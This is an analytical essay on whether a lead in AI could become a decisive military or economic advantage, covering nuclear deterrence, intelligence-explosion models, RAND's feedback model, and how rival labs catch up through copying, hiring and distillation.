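A better weapon has little effect until factories make it in quantity and soldiers learn to use it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains the spread of military innovations by states' *adoption capacity*, their ability to pay for a new way of fighting and reorganise their forces around it. The inventor may therefore gain less than a rival that adapts better. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies fought the major carrier battles of the Second World War.

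Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, similarly argues that a country gains most economically from a technology like electricity when it spreads through many industries, which takes decades and many trained people. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and his co-author Allan Dafoe therefore consider it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has advanced too slowly for AI to produce them by itself.

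Aschenbrenner argues that AI will solve robotics and that robot factories will then build more robot factories. If he is right, the history of electricity is a poor guide, because AI could do much of the learning and building that people once had to do. But his argument then depends on robotics as well as AI, and on a period of construction during which the follower's AI also improves. Present evidence slightly favours Ding, because the United States has the best models but ranked 21st for the share of people who use AI.

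Rivals would also adapt during a war. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides have answered drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. Whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army built around AI would have to replace its equipment constantly. Its strength would depend on how fast its factories could make replacements.

### The American nuclear monopoly

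The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in that period, or could have obtained one by building up its arsenal as fast as possible and threatening to bomb any country that began a nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike.

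The American government offered to give up its monopoly instead. The Baruch plan of 1946 would have put nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium under the control of a United Nations agency. It would also have removed the Security Council's permanent members' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because the United States and its allies could easily have outvoted him.

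One possible reason the US nuclear monopoly did not lead to domination is that it was never decisive. Readers of Bostrom's book argued about this in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of one of its chapters. One thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with the few weapons it had and made more while the Soviet Union was still reeling. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing a huge part of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, had a good air force to meet the bombers, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The reply seems stronger for the first years, when the United States had few bombs.

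The other possible reason is the damage that conquest by nuclear war would do. Bostrom calls the moral, economic, political and human damage almost unthinkably large, even for a country that nobody could bomb in return. Governments also dislike risking everything on an unprecedented and irreversible act. Within a group that seizes power, each member has to worry that a smaller group will push him out next.

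Some of these restraints would be weaker with AI. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without killing anyone. A government that refused to burn Soviet cities might well press that button. Aschenbrenner thinks that once the leader's victory was certain, it could avoid attacking its rivals by offering them safety and a share of the benefits in return for giving up the race. AI can also help with AI research, so a lead in AI could grow in a way that the American lead in atomic bombs could not.

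In other respects a leader in AI would be worse placed than the United States was in 1945. Its nearest rival is months behind, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to build its own atomic bomb. China and Russia also have nuclear weapons to fire back with, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1945.

### Disarming a nuclear power

Nuclear deterrence depends on a *second strike*, the ability to devastate an attacker even after being hit first. For the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez interviewed Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, two specialists in technology and national security. They doubt that AI will take this ability away, but they think a state that used AI to do so could threaten and coerce its rivals as no other state could.

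Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make a lead decisive. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a similar attack in more detail, with less exotic technology. An attacker would have to destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and missile silos, and prevent the defender from firing when its sensors detected the attack. It would then have to shoot down any missiles that survived. Pimpale leaves out bombers, which the attacker would also have to destroy on the ground or shoot down in the air.

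**Submarines** are the hardest part. Pimpale notes that a moving submarine sometimes leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Satellites with lasers might find even a stationary one at depths of up to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine continuously. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, adds that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could give early warning of submarines passing through.

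Physicists have also considered finding nuclear-powered submarines by the antineutrinos their reactors give off. These particles pass through seawater almost unhindered, but they also pass through nearly every detector. A Cold War study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, reached a rather negative conclusion about the idea, but *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) reconsiders it because detectors have improved.

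An attacker would need to find and destroy all of the submarines. Suppose a country has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is only 60 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, the attacker would need a 99 per cent chance against each. In practice the chances would not be independent, since one flaw in the tracking system could let several submarines escape together. The attacker also could not test the whole system in advance.

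**Mobile launchers, silos and bombers** are on or above land, where sensors work better. China and Russia can disperse missiles on vehicles, which are easy to destroy once found but hard to track. Radar satellites and patrolling drones could change that if AI combined their data quickly enough to aim at a moving target. Silos are in known places, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and their missiles can launch within minutes. Pimpale thinks an attacker could shorten the warning by firing missiles from submarines on low paths, so that they cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and could use hacking to make the defender doubt its sensors. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out that AI could also help the defender by making early-warning systems less likely to miss a real attack, which would give missiles and bombers a better chance of getting away.

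**Missile defence** would have to stop whatever missiles were left. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders intercepted 99 per cent of 300 missiles. The same success rate against 300 nuclear warheads would let three through. If a single surviving submarine fired 100 warheads, a defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one would have a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all.

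Pimpale accepts that such a defence has always been too expensive, but thinks AI could make it cheap. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the attacker can outspend the defender. If interceptors cost $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. That would take a hundredfold fall in cost, but he expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor's cost level with the missile's.

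Even tenfold looks ambitious on Pimpale's own figures. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research, development and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest goes on production, including parts and physical labour. Pimpale expects savings there too, because research and testing often make up most of a part's price. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

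AI could also weaken the moral restraint that held the United States back in the 1940s. Cold War planners expected a strike on enemy missiles to kill tens of millions through fallout. Pimpale thinks much more accurate weapons with very small warheads could reduce the toll to tens of thousands, which he considers within the range governments accept when they start wars.

The defender would respond long before any of this was ready, because no country could put up thousands of satellites and interceptors in secret. The United States plans to launch the first of its new radar satellites in 2028. The defender could build more launchers or new kinds of weapon. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) describes a Russian missile that could take roundabout routes to avoid radar, and notes that experts do not expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse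 soon, despite growing American defences. So a lead of a few months in AI models would not be enough for Pimpale's route. The leader would have to stay well ahead for the years that construction takes, or disable the weapons by hacking alone, and Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack launch-on-warning systems outright.

A country that feared losing its ability to strike back could also let machines order the retaliation, as the Soviet Union reportedly arranged in part with its Dead Hand system. According to the article in the Texas National Security Review, states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to take such risks with AI. A leader that came close to disarming its rival could therefore face a greater danger of accidental nuclear war.

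## How a lead could feed on itself

A follower can copy what the leader has already worked out, and in Gan's model this is enough to stop the gap from widening. A lead grows only if something outweighs this copying, and three feedback loops might. AI can speed up the research that improves AI, wide use can yield data and experience that improve it further, and the income from AI can buy more hardware.

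### AI that speeds up AI research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI researchers while the stock of chips stayed the same. All further progress would have to come from software, including training methods, data, model design and the tools that models use. If progress still kept accelerating, that would be a *software intelligence explosion*.

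The loop begins with a sudden increase in the number of researchers, because the chips that trained a model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that human researchers have been doubling the efficiency of AI software about every six months, and guess that the extra researchers would cut the doubling time to a month or two. The loop could start more slowly. If the first AI researchers needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

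Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months for it. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into eight months, though physical limits would eventually end the process.

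Eth and Davidson sum this up with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, at r = 1 they all take equally long, and at r = 3 each takes 63 per cent as long as the last. An explosion requires r to be above 1. Even at r = 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year if the first doubling took a month.

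Past estimates of r range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The most relevant one, for image recognition, is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. This estimate leaves out new abilities and gains from better prompts and tools, so Eth and Davidson guess that r for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4. All these figures come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year.

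### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

A million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon run short of computing power for experiments. Much of the past progress in software may have come from growth in computing power.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work more on prompts and tools, which need little computing power. Still, Eth and Davidson accept part of the objection, lowering their guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 and putting the chance of an explosion with fixed hardware at 30 to 60 per cent.

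The disagreement comes down to how well research labour can replace compute. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress = (researcher productivity)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

By this formula, AI that made every researcher 100 times as productive would speed up progress about 13-fold with no new chips. If every result needed a fixed amount of both labour and compute, the same gain in productivity would not speed up progress at all. We can't yet tell which is closer to the truth, because nobody has seen labour grow a hundredfold while compute stayed fixed.

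Training time is another obstacle, since a frontier model takes months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run took two months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the last, any number of runs would again fit into eight months. But gains used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the models, so this too would slow the explosion.

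An intelligence explosion in the leader's laboratory would not necessarily widen its lead. As in Kokotajlo's example, the effect would depend on how much of the new research the leader keeps secret.

### How much AI speeds up research today

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimated that if researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, their total output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. Other assumptions about how far code can replace the rest of a researcher's work change the estimate very little.

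A more serious problem is that AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or code of little use. Kwa therefore settles on about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. By Greenblatt's formula, research as a whole would then go about 1.7 times as fast with the same compute. That fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had brought it "well short of" a doubling in the pace of progress.

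OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes growing but incomplete automation. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of their own. They were also running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, though they had more chips too. Agents still did very little of the high-level planning. A human had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects that compute may hold research back more as other bottlenecks ease.

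Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It estimates that on 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

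More code and more experiments do not guarantee more discoveries. Reports of single successes are also a poor guide to the pace of discovery, because people mostly report the attempts that worked (METR, 2026). In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR instead looked for changes of pace in long public records. Discovery of security flaws had sped up sharply. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. But seven records of algorithmic efficiency, including the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of a chess program, showed no clear acceleration by August.

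METR found this puzzling and suggests that laboratories may be keeping such discoveries to themselves. We would also expect this if AI were speeding up research by less than a factor of two, because a speedup that small is hard to see in an uneven record. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise thinks AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview.

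On this evidence, the first loop is running but still weak. A follower whose models are a few months older gets much of the same help, so the leader's advantage from the loop is smaller than the full speed-up.

### Learning from use, and buying hardware

The second loop runs through customers. A company whose AI does a lot of real work learns where the AI fails and can use that to train the next model. The better model then attracts more work. This loop only requires a developer to learn faster from its customers than its rivals learn from theirs, so it works even without AI researchers.

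In the third loop, a company or country spends its income from AI on chips and data centres, which let it serve more customers and earn more. The supply of hardware limits how fast this loop can strengthen a lead. According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue grew in the first three months of 2026 at a rate that would multiply it by 81 in a year, but he thought the company could not keep that up because not enough compute was available.

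### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson, Eth's co-author, applies the same kind of reasoning to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Two economies that grow by the same percentage each year keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots could do every job, a country could use its output to make more workers, and those workers would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

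Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is the same for every country. At each moment the growth rate is k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster.

Suppose one group of countries starts with 60 per cent of world output and the other with 40. When the larger group's output has grown tenfold, the smaller group's has grown two and a half times, and the larger group's share is 86 per cent. When the larger group's output has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 per cent, and it has reached that share without attacking anyone. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to raise growth much.

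Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with its partners. Davidson thinks this is possible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

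Breaking off trade would also be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for instance, would have to work out for itself how to build ASML's machines before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that an economy doubling every year or faster would soon recover from even a large loss.

He is less sure how to answer the objection that the technology would spread to other countries. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. Their AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and both the factory and the robots would be in Germany. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led group of allies that extends today's chip controls to outgrow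 authoritarian countries.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrets would become easier to keep. Once AI did the research, no human would know the important details, so spies would have nobody to recruit. This is a better answer to the worry about leaks than to the German example, where the leader spreads its knowledge by selling it.

The members of a winning group might also fear each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold the group together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop a faction from breaking away.

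### RAND's model of the three loops

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, combines all three loops in one model. It defines a *decisive economic advantage* as an economic lead that feedback keeps widening until nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance. The advantage is in income, so it does not by itself give the leader the power to dominate others by force.

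The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower: Δx in the quality of their technology, Δz in how widely their economies use AI, and Δh in hardware. They are natural logarithms of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change as follows:

dΔx/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

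dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The first terms, φ, ξ and ψ, give the leader a head start that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. The λ terms describe how each gap would change on its own. If λ is negative, the gap closes as rivals copy and catch up, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. If λx is positive, better technology widens the technology gap by itself, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

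The other terms connect the gaps. β is the strength of learning from use, and ρ is how much use rises when technology improves. μ is how much of an income gap, Δy, turns into hardware. If the leader tries to use more AI than its hardware can run, τ limits its use, and it learns only from the AI it can run. In the version where investment responds quickly, Δy is Δx + Δz, or Δx + Δh when hardware is scarce. Slower investment delays the growth of an income gap but usually does not prevent it.

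Suppose there is no intelligence explosion, so every gap would close if left alone. With plenty of hardware, a technology gap can still keep growing. A gap of one unit sustains a gap in use of ρ/|λz|, and learning from that use widens the technology gap at the rate βρ/|λz|. The lead grows if this is faster than |λx|, the rate at which the technology gap closes, or in other words if

βρ > λx·λz

When hardware is scarce, the loop has to pass through income and investment. A technology gap of one unit then sustains a hardware gap of μ/(|λh| − μ), provided that μ is smaller than |λh|. The lead grows if

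βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

Sytsma gives values for several imagined futures. In his "stable gap", learning from use is weak, while in his "development flywheel" it is very strong but rivals also catch up faster:

| | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh | −0.15 each | −0.20 each |
| β | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ρ | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| μ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Plentiful hardware | 0.08 > 0.0225: lead grows | 0.81 > 0.04: lead grows |
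| Scarce hardware | 0.010 < 0.015: lead shrinks | 0.09 > 0.02: lead grows |

Both leads grow when hardware is plentiful. When hardware is scarce, the first lead shrinks, but so slowly that the gap would take about 32 years to halve. The flywheel lead still grows, but its logarithmic gap doubles about every four and a half years instead of about every year. Doubling a logarithmic gap squares the ratio, so under scarcity a leader with twice the follower's income would have four times the follower's income after four and a half years, and 16 times after nine.

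A shortage of chips can stop a leader from pulling further ahead by slowing its progress. But if the leader can use its higher income to buy most of the new hardware, the shortage hurts the follower more and can keep it behind.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values. In 20 to 24 per cent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the feedback was too weak and the lead faded. The share of runs in which the leader's income reached at least a hundred times the follower's within 20 years ranged from 39 per cent, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62 per cent, with a two-year head start and fast investment. In the remaining runs, the feedback was strong enough for the lead to grow, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's.

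A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many leads faded. In this model, the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead grows, and the head start mostly determines how large it gets in 20 years.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had an intelligence explosion (a positive λx). Another 80 reached it mainly by turning income into hardware, and only two by learning from use alone, because a shortage of hardware soon limited wider use. According to the online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one.

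Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader had five times its income. He tried two policies. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's chips and slows both its research and its construction. *Ecosystem containment* uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. These are the percentages of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap:

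| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Against an explosion, strong denial worked better if the follower acted early, succeeding about 25 per cent of the time when it began while the gap was still small. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force, but his results without an explosion support this less well. In those results, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and even at a fivefold gap a stronger policy raised the success rate from 30 to 93 per cent. Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader's chip supply depends on, and a country that is behind in both chips and models may not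 have that control.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

The simulation results depend on the values Sytsma put in, many of which he chose to cover a wide range because nobody knows the true ones. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. About 62 per cent of that range is above zero, so a similar share of the runs assumed self-reinforcing progress from the start. The fact that 96 per cent of the extreme outcomes involved an explosion is therefore weak evidence of how likely an explosion is.

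The other ranges also favour a growing lead. Sytsma drew β and ρ evenly between 0 and 1, and says there is no evidence to narrow either range. Their product averages 0.25. With no explosion, λx·λz can be at most 0.108, and the product of β and ρ exceeds even that in about 65 per cent of draws. So with plentiful hardware, most leads would grow even if nobody automated AI research.

The upper limit for λx comes from Eth and Davidson's work. Sytsma takes a fourfold speed-up in software from automated research and assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after rivals copy the leader. This gives about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. He also assumes that only the leader has automated research. A follower six months behind would probably automate its own research soon afterwards, and the leader would then lose much of this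 advantage, but λx stays fixed for all 20 years of a run. Sytsma notes that the lead could level off at a very large size if the follower caught up faster as the gap grew.

The same choice affects the results on intervention. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while its positive values average 0.25, so most explosions continued whatever the follower did. A policy that stopped the leader from automating its research might do much better than the table suggests.

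Finally, the model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Sytsma argues in an appendix that a decisive economic advantage remains possible without this, as long as people and AI can substitute for each other fairly well. It would be much harder to reach if some essential work needed people. Suppose a country has AI workers worth nine times its human workforce. If AI can do every job, 10 per cent more AI adds about 9 per cent to the country's effective labour. If AI and people are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the same increase adds only about 1 per cent. The leader could then gain very little income from adding more chips and models, because it would be short of people.

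## How followers catch up

Gan and Sytsma each use a single number for how fast a follower learns from the leader, but a real follower can learn in several ways. It can invent its own methods, copy published or leaked ideas, hire people who know them, train on a stronger model's answers, download open weights, or steal closed ones.

Each of these channels narrows a lead only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to laboratories with about a tenth of the leader's compute. Anthropic, for example, spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A method that makes everyone's chips twice as productive leaves that ratio unchanged.

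### Inventing new methods

A laboratory short of chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, found a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs. It also developed a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, that needs less computing power. Small laboratories may also take more risks, because a failed training run costs a leader many times more than it costs them.

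But researchers have to test their ideas, and Epoch AI finds that AI companies already use most of their compute for experiments. Some methods also save a larger share of compute in big training runs than in small ones, including the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, produced many of the field's most important advances. Epoch AI therefore expects leaders to invent at least as fast as followers, and this channel may well widen the gap.

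China may have a partial remedy. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that Chinese laboratories deliberately build on one another's methods, whereas in Silicon Valley engineers from different companies share technical secrets when they chat after work. A good idea from one Chinese laboratory can therefore reach many others quickly. But if the laboratory publishes it, American laboratories can read it too.

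### Copying ideas and hiring people

Copying takes less work than inventing because the follower can skip most of the experiments that failed. Sometimes a rough description is enough to work from. After DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar one in seven months from the broad outline of its design. On one measure of accuracy, the copy scored 80 to AlphaFold 2's 90, and it used roughly half the computing power.

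Followers did even better with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, in September 2024, and several laboratories had their own within months. Epoch AI heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the advance about two weeks after the announcement. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. If the guess is right, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a tenth of the compute, though reasoning was an unusually large advance.

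Copying also takes time. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently still have to find out what works, even with other people's ideas to draw on. The leader can also copy from the follower, most easily when the follower publishes its models.

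Hiring brings in knowledge that nobody has written down. Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that contracts and trade-secret law can forbid an employee to pass on specific secrets, but can't stop her from using her general skill in a new job. He notes that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, and sees this movement of people as one reason breakthroughs rarely stay in one country.

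At present, hiring probably helps the leading country more than the follower. According to Epoch AI, the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salary is still about twice as high after adjusting for differences in prices. However, one experienced researcher who goes home can take a lot of know-how along.

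### Distillation

In *distillation*, a developer trains a weaker model, the student, on a stronger model's answers to many questions. The stronger model is called the teacher. Originally, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. A rival that sees only the finished answers gets less information from each one.

Distillation is common and often uncontroversial, since developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. It appeals to companies short of chips because an answer that took a lot of computing to produce can be used to train many models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models further. The researchers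 warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

The savings depend on how many abilities the student has to learn. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, Epoch AI found that the students matched models that had needed roughly hundreds of times more compute on one mathematics test, but the saving on a science test was only severalfold. There is little evidence on broad ability. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of its recipe and probably accounted for only part of the saving. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than their teachers, yet people who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56 per cent of the time.

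A student model that is too small performs much worse than its teacher. R1, the teacher, solved 79.8 per cent of the problems on AIME, a hard mathematics contest. A student with 32 billion parameters (weights) solved 72.6 per cent, one with 7 billion solved 55.5 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 per cent.

Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably cuts the compute a follower needs for broad ability severalfold, but not tenfold. The leader's remaining advantage is its compute lead divided by that reduction. If the leader has ten times the compute, a threefold reduction leaves it with an effective advantage of 3.3 times, and a fivefold reduction leaves it with 2 times.

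These ratios translate roughly into months. The computing used in frontier training grows about fivefold a year, and Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. Together they improve the leader's position 20-fold a year. If the follower has equally good methods, its lag in months is 12 × ln(remaining gap) / ln(20):

| Saving from distillation | Remaining gap | Lag |
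|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 months |
| Threefold | 3.3 | 5 months |
| Fivefold | 2 | 3 months |
| Tenfold | 1 | None |

A real follower would take time to copy the leader's methods, which would lengthen the lag. The results are close to the four to eight months found in most measurements, so Epoch AI's estimates are at least plausible. But the results depend heavily on the tenfold gap in compute. Parrack thinks a leading American laboratory has only 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. With that gap, a threefold saving would cut the lag to under a month. Chinese models trail by more than that, so either the compute gap is larger, distillation saves less, or Chinese laboratories are slow to copy methods.

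Distillation may also be losing importance. Lambert and Epoch AI both argue that models now learn many of their skills by trial and error during reinforcement learning, which a student model has to go through itself. The follower must therefore build the practice tasks and pay for the computing.

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of training on Claude's answers on an industrial scale, in breach of its terms. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Most concerned coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published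 *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

The accusation involves far more data for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates, from a count of at least 10 million exchanges, that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion to distil R1 into smaller models, so MiniMax would have had plenty. By the same method, DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude come to about 1.5 billion tokens, too little to explain much of its progress by volume alone. Those exchanges may have been more useful than their number suggests, because DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning.

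The American government took up the accusation in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built a platform for copying American models and had used Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. China rejected the claim and insisted that its progress was independent, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the American claim.

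华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that one Moonshot employee answered the charge with a joke. He said that Fable came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so his company must have set a world record by making a frontier model in 15 days. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 in early June, about five weeks before K3. That is too short to train such a model from the beginning, but long enough to improve a nearly finished one with Fable's answers, so his reply rules out only the most extreme version of the charge.

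People who know the industry also disagree about how much distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data (AsiaOne). Fedasiuk (2026) takes the second view in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, although he favours sanctions on laboratories that commit fraud. He thinks R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and that ending unauthorised distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

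American companies have since made distillation harder. Anthropic built tools to recognise distillation traffic and shares warning signs with other laboratories. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic also stopped users from rewriting earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. By mid-October, the American government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for distillation.

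There is some evidence that the safeguards work. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person who blamed the delay partly on better protection against distillation. This is one anonymous account of one model, and Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November. But we would expect a delay if distillation saves a follower a good deal of compute without replacing its own research.

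### Open weights and stolen weights

A follower that downloads an open-weight model avoids the whole cost of training it. Developers have derived more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026). Downloading most helps countries without a strong laboratory of their own, and Lambert expects many governments to start building national AI this way.

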